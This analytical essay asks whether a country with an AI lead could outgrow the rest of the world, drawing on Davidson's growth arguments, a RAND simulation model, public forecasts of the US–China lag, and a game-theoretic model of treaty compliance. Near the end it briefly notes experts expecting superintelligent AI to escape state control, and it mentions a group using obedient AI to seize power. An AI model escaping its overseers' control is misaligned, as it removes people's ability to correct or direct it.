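In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that an economic lead could widen without any increase in the lag. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.) At present a country cannot turn steel and electricity into more workers. With AGI and robots it can, so more output buys more labour, which produces more output. Together with feedback loops that already exist, this could make the growth rate itself rise as the economy grows. Davidson calls this superexponential growth and illustrates it with the equation

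Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t).

Y0 is output at the start, t is time in years, and k sets the strength of the feedback. The equation describes an economy whose growth rate at any moment is k times its current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

If a leader starts at 2, a follower starts at 1, and k = 0.01, the leader initially grows at 2% a year and the follower at 1%. After 25 years the leader has reached 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4 and the follower 1/(1 − 0.25) = 1.33, so the ratio has risen from 2 to 3. After 45 years they are at 20 and 1.82, and the ratio is 11. By then the leader is growing at 20% a year and the follower still at less than 2%.

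The lag in this example is always 50 years, which is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's starting point. The equation also gives the leader infinite output at year 50, which is impossible, so it can only describe growth before some limit takes effect.

In Davidson's example, a country whose economy is 50% larger than another's is about 14 years ahead if both grow at 3% a year. If growth later accelerates until output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings. The leader then produces 128 times as much as the follower, or more than 99% of their combined output.

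Whether growth would accelerate like this is disputed, and Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed it up much. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considers nine counterarguments, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation. It judges most of them unlikely to be decisive, but concludes that nobody should yet be highly confident of explosive growth. Binder's tables support a growth rate far above today's, but they cannot show that the rate would keep rising, because that depends on technology that does not exist yet.

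### Can one country outgrow all the others?

Countries trade, so the relevant economic unit is the trading bloc. Davidson points out that the United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while other countries kept trading with each other, their combined economy would start out three times as large and would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

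Davidson thinks AI could take a country past that mark. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would have 72% of the total, and the same increase would give China two thirds. But Britain's rise took four centuries and never brought it near half. Davidson also notes that the United States and its allies already have a majority. His figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5%, so the bloc would lose its majority if Canada left.

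To go from a quarter of world output to half, a country must triple its output while everyone else's stands still. If its output doubled every year, it would need a head start of about 19 months, longer than the lag of two to eight months that most analysts measured in 2026. To do it with a six-month head start, the country would have to double its output roughly every four months.

Davidson makes a similar calculation for a single company that has the best AI to itself. He supposes that it acquires $1 trillion of robots and factories and then has nine months before its rivals catch up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. To overtake it, the company would have to double its own capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. At Binder's rate of one doubling a year, it would reach only $1.7 trillion. Davidson thinks the company would probably fail, though he later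 raised his estimate of its chances because its AI might already have rapidly improved itself before the nine months began.

A leader that wanted to cut itself off would also have to replace what it buys from others. The machines that print the most advanced chips, for example, come from a single Dutch company, ASML. Davidson argues that a leader with more than half of world output could withstand the loss of trade. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, each country's share of world output would stay the same, and the leader would still be on course to outgrow the rest. Knowing this, the others might accept trade on terms that preserved the leader's advantage.

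That answer assumes that both sides lose equally. If a leader with 60% of world output lost two thirds of its output while the others lost one third of theirs, its share would fall to 43%. Davidson thinks a gradual separation is more plausible than a sudden one, and it would give both the leader and the others time to build their own suppliers.

A bloc might also hesitate because its members could later do the same to each other. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them could band together and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who saw this coming might prefer a rule against starting. Davidson finds two replies convincing. A shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a government can stop part of its own country from breaking away. The second reply applies only to a single country,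 and today only an alliance has a majority.

### Would rivals still be able to copy?

Davidson's biggest doubt is about diffusion. The leader has to discover new technology, while others can copy it, and copying is how Japan and China grew so quickly in the twentieth century. To prevent copying, the American government would have to stop its companies from making very profitable sales abroad. The United States would be poorer for a time, though its share of the world economy would rise.

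Companies would also want to use their AI where the factories and workers are, and most of those are outside the United States. An American system might teach German workers to build robots in German factories, and those robots would build more robots there. Davidson tentatively concludes that a leader could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. He also considers a small group that seizes power and uses obedient AI to run the economy.

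Kokotajlo replied that much less effort would be needed, because diffusion falls once AIs replace human researchers. Leaks, spying and the study of a rival's products happen at human speed. Even if the leader's technology improved a hundred times as fast, a human engineer abroad would still need about as long as before to take a machine apart and work out how to make it. Fewer people would know anything worth stealing, and a human spy could not join a research team made up entirely of AIs.

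The size of a lead depends heavily on how fast rivals can copy the leader's technology. Suppose copying takes a year and the technology becomes twice as good every month. By the time the copy is ready, the leader's technology is 4,096 times better than the version that was copied. If the rival's AI makes copying a hundred times as fast, the work takes less than four days and the copy is almost up to date.

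Davidson answered that copying should speed up about as much as inventing, since the rival would have AI as well and would start with more clues. He also doubted that spies and hackers had ever accounted for much diffusion compared with products and publications. Kokotajlo agreed that copying could keep pace if both sides had AI of similar quality, but thought that during very rapid progress a system six months behind would be far too weak. Davidson accepted that the difference could be huge for a while, but said that software progress would eventually level off. The rival would then have equally good AI, while the growth of factories and robots might continue for years.

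So they disagree mainly about whether the leader can build most of the world's useful machinery before its rivals' AI catches up. Binder estimates that production would at first take several years to double, which favours Davidson. But that estimate assumes no new technology, and Kokotajlo expects the leader's AI to invent much faster ways of building things.

### The RAND model

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) built a model for the RAND Corporation in which the follower's catch-up competes with the lead's tendency to reinforce itself. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as an early lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance in time to matter. The term refers only to economic resources, which a state may or may not use to dominate others.

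The model has two blocs and tracks three gaps between them: technology quality (x), how widely each bloc uses AI in its economy (z), and hardware such as chips and data centres (h). It measures each gap as a logarithm, so 0 means equality, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. The gaps change according to three equations:

- Technology: dx/dt = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)
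- Deployment: dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)
- Hardware: dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, and they fade after a set time. Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks on its own. A negative λ means the follower catches up, so at λ = −0.14, half of the gap disappears in about five years. A positive λx means better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can copy it, which Sytsma treats as an intelligence explosion.

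The other terms link the gaps to each other. Wider use of AI produces experience and data that improve the technology (β), and better technology encourages wider use (ρ). A bloc cannot use more AI than its hardware can run, so a hardware shortage holds back deployment (τ). The last term, μ, is the extent to which the income gap, y, turns into a hardware gap as the richer bloc buys more chips.

Now suppose that the head start is over, hardware is plentiful and the follower catches up in both technology and deployment, so that λx and λz are both negative. The lead can still grow. A technology gap of size x widens the deployment gap until catch-up balances it, at z = ρx/|λz|. That deployment gap then adds βρx/|λz| a year to the technology gap, while catch-up removes |λx|x. The addition is larger when

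βρ > λxλz.

With both λ at −0.14, the right-hand side is 0.0196. If β and ρ are both 0.10, their product is 0.01 and the gaps close. If both are 0.15, the product is 0.0225 and the gaps widen at −0.14 + 0.15 = 0.01 a year, so the log gap takes about 69 years to double. A leader with twice the follower's income would take that long to reach four times, and about 190 years to reach a hundred times. With β and ρ at 0.5 and hardware never running short, the same leader would reach a hundred times in about five years. Depending on β and ρ, which nobody has measured, a lead could widen too slowly to matter to any living politician or fast enough to be decisive within one or two terms of office.

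When chips are scarce, the leader can still widen its lead by spending its extra income on them. If investment also responds quickly to higher productivity, the lead widens when βμ > λx(λh + μ). With λx and λh both at −0.14, any β above 0.056 is enough at μ = 0.1, which Sytsma compares to a wartime mobilisation. At μ = 0.003, which reflects spending on cloud computing in 2025, β would have to exceed 6, far outside the model's range. Whether a chip shortage holds the leader back or protects its position thus depends largely on how much of its income it spends on chips.

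### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, each time drawing the uncertain parameters at random from wide ranges. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Investment responded quickly to differences in productivity in half of the runs and slowly in the other half. Each run covered 20 years, and Sytsma counted those in which the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's.

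| Length of head start | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

In total, 2,024 runs reached a hundredfold gap. In about a fifth of the runs the gaps tended to close, and this share hardly changed with the length of the head start. A longer head start gives the leader a larger initial gap, but the feedbacks determine whether it then grows or shrinks. The remaining runs, more than a quarter of the total, were heading for divergence but had not reached a hundredfold gap by year 20. On average, the leader's income in those runs was only about 30% higher than the follower's.

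Almost all of the hundredfold gaps, 1,942, occurred in runs with an intelligence explosion. Another 80 came from reinvestment in hardware, and only two came from the loop between technology and deployment alone, because a shortage of hardware usually limits deployment. The 1,942 include every run that reached a hundredfold gap with a positive λx, even if other feedbacks did much to widen the gap, so it does not follow that self-improving AI is needed in 96% of cases. According to Sytsma's shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. The fastest runs took about three years.

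Sytsma also tested how the follower could respond once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's research and its expansion of hardware, for example through controls on chips and supply chains. "Ecosystem containment" limits how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI. The table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that each response prevented within the 20 years.

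| Follower's response | Intelligence explosion | No intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works badly against an intelligence explosion because it leaves the main cause, a self-reinforcing technology gap, in place. The strong version lowers λx by only 0.06, for example from 0.3 to 0.24. Without an intelligence explosion, the same policy can weaken several links at once and move the system back towards convergence. However, the high success rates are based on only about 80 runs and on the assumption that a follower with a fifth of the leader's income could still impose such restrictions.

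Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with an intelligence explosion, where strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if it began early enough. It fits the runs without an intelligence explosion less well, because strong denial worked about equally well in them across a range of early starting points.

### Why the shares are not probabilities

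The shares of runs depend on the ranges from which Sytsma drew the parameters, so a hundredfold gap in half of the runs does not mean a 50% chance of one. Sytsma warns against reading the shares as forecasts. The most important range is for λx, which runs from −0.30 to 0.50 with every value equally likely, so λx is positive in 62.5% of draws. In this model a positive λx always leads to divergence, so the choice of range alone ensured that most runs would diverge.

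The upper end of that range comes from a rough calculation. Sytsma assumes that AI makes software progress four times as fast, that half of software progress counts towards a country's overall technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. Software currently improves at a logarithmic rate of about 1.4 a year, so the result is 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.5. If the leader kept only a twentieth of the speed-up, the upper end would be about 0.1, and λx would be positive in 25% of draws instead of 62.5%.

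Sytsma acknowledges that there is no evidence for the values of β and ρ, each of which can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Even with the fastest catch-up the model allows, about 65% of draws from that range would satisfy βρ > λxλz. The results are useful for showing which feedbacks could turn a small lead into a large one and how the follower's options differ between them, but a government cannot use them to estimate how likely this is.

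Income is also an imperfect guide to power, since a much poorer follower may still have nuclear weapons. The model has only two blocs, so the follower cannot find allies. It assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and remains under its owners' control.

The model leaves out chance, which is its most important omission for a leader wondering whether it will be overtaken. Progress is smooth, with no unexpected discoveries or failed projects. Once the head start is over, the gaps either close or widen, and when they close, the follower catches up with the leader but does not pass it. The model therefore cannot show whether the leader would end up weaker.

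### Where a widening lead would stop

In the runs that diverge, the gap grows without limit because catch-up never gets stronger. Sytsma notes that catch-up might strengthen as the gap widens, because a follower then has more to copy and gains more by copying it. Suppose that a log gap initially grows at 0.3 a year and that this rate falls by 0.1 for every unit of gap. Growth stops when the gap reaches 3, when the leader has about 20 times as much as the follower. If the rate falls by only 0.05 per unit, the gap stops at 6, or about 400 times. In both cases the gap has a limit, but the leader stays far ahead. And if Kokotajlo is right that copying becomes harder as AI takes over research, catch-up could instead weaken as the gap grows.

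Technology also has limits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how far they are from today's systems. It measures the distance in effective compute, which counts better software and chips as additional computing power. Software could improve by a factor of about 10^12 and chip technology by about 10^6. Chip production could grow by a factor of about 10^5 with the energy available on Earth, and by a further factor of 10^9 with all the energy of the Sun. These figures are rough; the software figure comes from comparing the computation in a human lifetime of learning with that used to train a hypothetical future AI model, then adding a guess about how much better than the brain an algorithm could be.

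A factor of 10^12 is about 40 doublings. If software efficiency doubled every month, the leader would reach the physical limit after a little over three years, and a follower with a six-month lag would reach it six months later. Until the leader reached the limit, it would be ahead by a factor of 64, which would give it several years to use its advantage. Progress could also slow long before the limit, because further improvements become harder to find or because governments restrict them, and the follower would then catch up sooner.

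The limits on software and chip design are the same for everyone, so the leader eventually loses its technological advantage. The limit on production depends on how much energy, land and raw material a state controls. If two states have identical technology but one has a hundred times the resources, it can produce a hundred times as much. Davidson therefore thinks a leader could make a temporary lead permanent by seizing resources in space before the others catch up.

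## What do forecasts say about how long a lead would last?

A forecast that China will be six months behind in 2028 leaves open whether six months would be enough to dominate anyone and whether China would ever catch up. Public forecasts deal mostly with the lag. At least seven since 2025 predict its size or when Chinese models will catch up. At least five address whether a lag would be decisive. At least three raise the possibility of a permanent lead, but none of those three assigns it a probability.

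### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's research group. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025) describes month by month how superhuman AI might arrive. It draws on extrapolated trends in compute, algorithms and test scores, about 25 tabletop exercises, and comments from more than 100 people. In its scenario, the leading Chinese company is about six months behind the leading American one in mid-2026. China steals the weights of the American company's best model in February 2027, and by August the gap has narrowed to two months.

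The capability gap still grows. In the scenario, AI makes the American company's research on algorithms 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 as it would be without AI, so at that pace a six-month lag equals nine months of ordinary research. The speedup reaches 10 times in June 2027 and 25 times in August, so a two-month lag then equals 20 to 50 months of ordinary research.

A companion essay, AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, derives China's lag from shares of compute. It estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%. But American chips are spread over many companies, and the essay assumes that China would put most of its own into one national project. That project would have 10% of the world's compute in 2027, compared with 15–20% for the leading American project. Because this difference is modest, the group expected China to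 lag by three to six months through 2028. After that, the lead depends on how well chip controls are enforced. If enforcement stays poor, a slight American lead in 2027 shrinks to almost nothing in 2030, while strict enforcement gives a strong lead that lasts to 2035 and beyond.

The essay is less convincing about talent. It grants for the sake of argument that China might have two to four times as many good researchers, but dismisses that advantage because, in the group's model, a thousandfold increase in talent speeds up progress only 25 times. If speed rises with a constant power of the number of researchers, those figures imply a power of about 0.47, so four times as many researchers would make progress 1.9 times as fast. The true figure is probably lower, since the model's artificial researchers are also better than most human ones. A 1.9-fold speedup would be a considerable advantage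 if China and its rival had equal compute, but they do not.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded the six-month prediction as "basically right" in their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Epoch AI's index showed a lag of about four months, but they suspected that was too low. With a four-month lag, China would already have had a model that matched Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April, and they thought China did not.

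The prediction was not difficult. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven, so a forecaster who expected the average to continue would have done nearly as well. In the scenario, the Chinese government also merges its AI companies in mid-2026, but Lifland and colleagues found no sign of this. Chinese companies stayed close without the concentration of chips that keeps them close in the scenario. Distillation, which a comparison of compute leaves out, may be part of the reason.

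The group's forecasts suggest that the American lead could be almost gone when superintelligence arrives. *Why America Wins* concedes that China would be in a strong position if AI did not begin to improve itself rapidly until the 2030s. The group estimates that progress has since been only 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. In *AI 2040*, which AI Futures Project published in July 2026, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing to stop it. The American lead would also have almost disappeared by 2030 if chip controls were poorly enforced.

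The AI Futures Project also advocates policies. *Why America Wins* urges stricter chip controls, and *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence until 2040. A forecast that stricter controls would add at least five years of leadership is a strong argument for them, so readers have reason to check its assumptions.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 14, 2026) presents two possible futures. In one, the United States tightens its chip controls and stops Chinese companies from distilling American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and the lead is growing. In the other, the loopholes stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. The paper's introduction also mentions China overtaking the United States, but the scenario does not.

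Anthropic bases the longer lead on compute. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. It does not explain how a ratio of 11 to 1 would produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, and it gives neither scenario a probability. The AI Futures Project started from a ratio of 5 to 1 and estimated a lead of three to six months, mainly because it expected China to concentrate its chips.

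Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. It competes with Chinese developers, wants to stop them from training on its models' answers, and would gain from government help in exporting American AI. ThePrint's *Anthropic paints two pictures of AI in 2028* (2026) notes that the paper appeared while President Trump was visiting China, and The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* says the timing was no coincidence. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's confidence to religious dogma.

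The forecast may still be right, and it is starting to be tested. The November rule on foreign data centres closes one of the loopholes Anthropic listed, and American companies have tightened their defences against distillation. If the first scenario is right and both measures hold, the lag should grow from a few months to at least a year by 2028.

### Predictions that China will catch up

Other people who sell AI expect the opposite. A June 2026 blog post, WDSEGA's *Musk*, reports that Elon Musk expected Chinese models to catch up with Claude by early 2027, and that Tang Jie of Z.ai replied that it would happen sooner. Musk owns a competitor of Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Tang runs research at one of the Chinese companies developing those models. Tang had earlier argued at a summit that the gap might be widening. At the same summit, eWeek reported, Lin Junyang, the technical lead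 of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American laboratories had 10 to 100 times the computing resources of Chinese ones.

The annual State of AI report predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American labs on a major leaderboard, a prediction due to be graded in October 2026. By the middle of the year, according to State of AI, Chinese models had reached the top five on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers, but not first place. In July the Chinese model Kimi K3 came first in a ranking of front-end coding, so the grade depends on whether that ranking counts as a major leaderboard.

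The same problem affects the historical record. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American. But Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as Futurism reported, found that American and Chinese models had "traded places at the top of performance rankings multiple times since early 2025". Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, while Stanford measured the lead, 2.7% in March 2026, from users' votes. A forecaster who counts every change at the top of a popularity ranking will conclude that leads last a few months, but one who uses Epoch AI's index will conclude that the American lead has never ended.

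In May 2025 Recorded Future, a company that sells intelligence about security threats, estimated the lag at three to six months and thought it was shortening. The estimate was about right for the following year and a half, but the measurements since then show no consistent shortening.

### What forecasting platforms and surveys ask

Crowd-forecasting platforms have many questions about AI, but few about the lag between the two countries and even fewer about one state dominating the rest.

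The forecasting group Sentinel comes closest. In April 2026 its forecasters expected an open model to reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview around December 15, about eight months after Anthropic gave partners access to it. Their 90% range ran from May 2026 to May 2028, which covers every lag from about one month to about two years. They later gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would score at least 160 on Epoch AI's index by March 2027. (When Lifland and colleagues wrote their August update, the best American score was 161.)

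In Metaculus' *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* (2024), 37 people on the large public forecasting site gave an 81% chance that there would be. The question opened in January 2024 and resolved as "yes" five weeks later. Chinese models were at least four months behind at the time, so "frontier" cannot have meant level with the leader. In a follow-up, Metaculus' *If at least one frontier AI model has been trained* (2024), 27 forecasters gave a 71% chance that such a model would be trained mainly on Chinese chips. That forecast bears on whether chip controls can preserve a lead, but not on how long one would last.

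The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* includes a question on who will train a model with at least 10^27 computing operations before June 2027. In December 2025, the consensus forecast was an 81% chance that an American organisation would do so and a 55% chance that a foreign one would. The foreign organisation need not be Chinese, and a model's capability depends only partly on its training compute.

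Expert surveys also don't forecast how long a lead would last. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks specialists to predict the test scores of open-source and proprietary models in 2025, 2027 and 2030 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Their answers give a capability gap between open and proprietary models, not a lag between China and America. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* presents another round of the survey, which covered the use of AI in AI research, one of the forces that could widen a lead.

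### Would a lag of months be decisive?

Aschenbrenner (2024) argued that if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, a lead of months could plausibly be decisive, because a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from AI far above it. The claim is often repeated without that condition, but *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes the original sentence, which includes it.

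American companies have been months ahead since he wrote this without the United States coming to dominate China, but this does not refute him because his condition has not yet been met. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2026 that AI made software engineers at the leading companies twice as fast. He also estimated that a company would rather give up its human engineers than its coding AI once the speedup reached 20. To get there, the gain over unaided work (the speedup minus one) has to grow from 1 to 19. If it doubles every five months, as he estimated, that would take a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the condition might begin to hold in 2028.

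Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, thinks even a three-month lead could matter. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, he imagines China learning that America will reach superintelligence three months before it does and considering an attack on American data centres.

Others doubt that the contest will have a winner. In *The Myth of the AI Race*, a January 2026 essay for Foreign Affairs, former senior Pentagon official Colin Kahl wrote that the most plausible outcome is "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", though he gave no probability or dates. American companies have about 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese ones about 10%, so he expects the United States to stay ahead in the most advanced models and the services built on them. China could lead in spreading cheaper models around the world and in putting AI into factories, machines and infrastructure. Kahl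 thought this became more likely after Trump decided in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's second-best chip to China. If he is right, each country will have a way to punish the other for breaking an agreement, even if China never catches up in models.

Wang, a commentator quoted by the Lowy Institute, also rejects the idea of a decisive strategic advantage and sees no clear end point to the race. Wang adds that China might do better once compute is no longer the main bottleneck. An advantage in chips would then stop protecting the American lead, even if the chip controls still worked.

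The disagreement is partly about how easily a follower can copy the leader. Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser until 2025, and Feldman address this in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Their planning scheme combines this question with two others: whether AI progresses to superintelligence, and whether China is racing to the frontier or prefers to spread existing technology. Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds.

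| | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, China racing | Whoever is first may gain a lasting advantage | Powerful AI spreads quickly and any lead is short |
| Superintelligence, China not racing | The United States is alone at the top | The United States has a "fleeting unipolar window" |
| Limited AI, China racing | A long contest over innovation | A contest to sell and deploy AI fastest |
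| Limited AI, China not racing | A comfortable American lead | AI spreads like earlier technologies |

Sullivan and Feldman present their scheme as an aid to planning and do not assign probabilities. They do, however, describe how gaining a lead could shorten it. They expect that if the United States reached superintelligence while China was holding back, China would start racing almost overnight. A leader whose rival is holding back therefore cannot assume that the rival will continue to do so.

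### Could a lead become permanent?

Anthropic made the boldest prediction of a permanent lead in 2023, when it was raising money. According to TechCrunch, as quoted by Amadori and colleagues, it told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The prediction was about companies rather than countries, and it gave investors a reason to invest before the supposed deadline.

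The later cycles have only begun, so the prediction could still come true, but the evidence so far is against it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from a much smaller company, was about three months behind in December 2026. The gap between the front-runners also seems to have shrunk. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog suggests that the group put the leading company's actual lead at zero to two months, compared with the three to nine months imagined in *AI 2027*. Anthropic's own 2028 paper allows that the Chinese industry could nearly catch up, which is hard to reconcile with a lead that nobody can close.

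Dario Amodei was more cautious in a later essay, which Amadori and colleagues also quote. He described an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand, as an optimistic possibility. Sullivan and Feldman treat a lead that makes catching up impossible as an extreme case and do not plan around it.

A state's dominance would be permanent only if its lead became impossible to close, it kept control of its AI, and its own political system survived. Amadori and colleagues find that experts disagree about whether a state could keep control, with many expecting superintelligent AI to escape it. They also consider the winner's internal stability uncertain. If each of the three conditions had an even chance of being met, independently of the others, the chance of permanent dominance would be one in eight.

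### From a forecast to a hazard

To use a forecast in calculations about cooperation, a government has to convert it into h, the chance in each period that the leader is overtaken. If h is constant, the expected lead is 1/h periods, so an expected lead of two years means h is 0.5 per year.

| Expected lead | h per year | Still ahead after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
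| 2 years | 0.5 | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 5 years | 0.2 | 64% | 33% | 11% |
| 10 years | 0.1 | 81% | 59% | 35% |

The two years have to be the average length of the lead. If a forecaster instead means that the lead has an even chance of ending within two years, then (1−h)² = 0.5, where h is the chance that it ends in any given year. That gives an h of about 0.29 and an expected lead of 3.4 years.

Readers can also easily confuse how long a lead lasts with the lag, which is how far behind the follower is. Anthropic's 12 to 24 months is a lag, and a country could stay 12 months ahead for a century. Suppose the leader advances at a steady pace and the follower makes as much progress in one month as the leader does in r months. A lag of L months then disappears after L/(r−1) months. If the follower is 25% faster, a six-month lag lasts two years, and a lag of 12 to 24 months lasts four to eight years.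 If the follower is no faster, it never catches up and h is zero.

Of the forecasts above, only *Why America Wins* comes close to giving a duration. From the end of 2026, a lead that vanishes in 2030 has three or four years left, so h is between about 0.25 and 0.33. A lead that lasts to 2035 or later has at least eight years left, so h is at most about 0.12. These conversions assume that the lead is lost once a rival draws level and that the risk is the same every year. If the lead shrank steadily instead, the risk of losing it would be low in 2027 and much higher around 2030.

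The historical record gives another estimate. On Epoch AI's index, the United States was never overtaken in 2023, 2024 or 2025. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has not happened yet, adds two imaginary years, one with an overtaking and one without. One overtaking in five years gives an h of 0.2, or an expected lead of five years. This estimate is very rough because it rests on only three real years, and it assumes that AI research will go on much as before.

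The same average cannot include a chance that the lead is permanent. Suppose a government thinks its lead has a 90% chance of being the ordinary kind, with an h of 0.5, and a 10% chance of never ending. The average length is then infinite, which would make h zero, even though the lead will probably end within two years. Counting "never" as 100 years does not help much. The average becomes 11.8 years and h about 0.085, which implies a 16% chance of losing the lead within two years, whereas the chance given the government's beliefs is 0.9 × 0.75, or 67.5%.

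Averaging the two hazards instead of the two durations gives an h of 0.45. This is nearly right for the next two years and badly wrong later, because it puts the chance of still leading after ten years at about 0.25% when it is really just over 10%. The government needs to keep two numbers, the probability p that the lead is permanent and the hazard h if it is not. The chance of still being ahead after n years is then

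p + (1−p)(1−h)ⁿ.

The leader's estimate of p should also rise with each year it stays ahead, because that is evidence that the lead may be permanent. With the numbers above, a government that starts at 10% should be at 47% if it is still ahead after three years and at 78% after five. If it keeps its agreements because it fears a later reversal, that fear will weaken each year that nobody overtakes it.

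## Why would a leader that expects to be overtaken keep an agreement?

A leader that expects to fall behind can still break an agreement today and benefit until a rival catches up. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long the benefit lasts and how badly the leader will need the agreement afterwards. A simple, made-up model can illustrate this choice with numbers.

### A leader that may lose its lead

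Suppose the leader can break the Outer Space Treaty's ban on claiming asteroids, nobody can stop it, and nobody restores the ban once it is broken. Breaking the ban is worth g per year to the leader for as long as it leads. Each year there is a chance h that a rival permanently overtakes the leader. From then on, the former leader is better off by ℓ per year if the ban has survived than if it has collapsed.

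The leader can break the ban now, or wait a year and decide again. If it is still ahead next year, waiting has cost it g and changed nothing else. If a rival has overtaken it, the ban is still in force and protects it from then on. That protection starts next year and is worth

δℓ + δ²ℓ + δ³ℓ + … = δℓ/(1−δ)

today. The leader turns out to need it with probability h, so waiting is at least as good as breaking the ban when

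g ≤ δhℓ/(1−δ).

The leader faces the same choice every year that it stays ahead. If waiting is better than breaking the ban in one of those years, it is better in all of them, so the leader keeps the ban until it loses the lead.

With δ = 0.95, g = 1 and ℓ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 9.5h. The leader complies if h is at least about 0.105, which means an expected lead of at most 9.5 years. If h is zero, the right-hand side is zero, and the leader breaks the ban no matter how patient it is.

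The condition holds exactly when the expected lead, 1/h, is no longer than (ℓ/g) × δ/(1−δ). The table gives this limit in years for g = 1.

| δ | ℓ = 0.25 | ℓ = 0.5 | ℓ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 24.8 | 49.5 | 99 |
| 0.95 | 4.8 | 9.5 | 19 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.6 | Never complies | Never complies | 1.5 |

The AI Futures Project's forecast for poorly enforced chip controls implied an h of 0.25 to 0.33. A leader that believed this forecast would keep the ban at ℓ = 0.5, whether δ was 0.95 or 0.9. The forecast for strict controls implied an h of at most 0.12, which is close to the threshold for keeping the ban at δ = 0.95 and well below it at δ = 0.9. So better chip controls could make the leader less inclined to keep its other agreements.

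The relevant δ is that of whoever decides whether to comply. Suppose a government has a 75% chance of still being in office next year and cares only about its own time in office. Its δ falls from 0.95 to about 0.71, and with ℓ = 0.5 it complies only if it expects the lead to end within about 15 months. The government may therefore ignore good reasons for the country to keep the ban.

### What the old leader stands to lose

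ℓ is the difference between two futures, so it can be small even when the old leader badly needs protection. Suppose that a ban the new leader respects is worth 1 a year to the old one. If the old leader kept the ban, the new leader respects it with a probability of 70%, and if the old leader broke it, with a probability of 20%. Then ℓ is 0.5. If the new leader would break the ban in any case, ℓ is zero. It is also zero if the new leader would respect the ban in any case, because the old leader can then take the asteroids first and enjoy protection later. A follower that wants the leader to hold back should therefore avoid promising to honour the ban unconditionally.

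The old leader may also keep part of what it took. If its mines still bring in 0.3 a year after it has lost the lead, ℓ drops from 0.5 to 0.2, and it complies only if it expects its lead to last at most 3.8 years, down from 9.5. Nuclear weapons might not secure those mines, since the old leader would be as reluctant to risk a nuclear war over an asteroid as the follower was before.

### Why would the new leader honour the ban?

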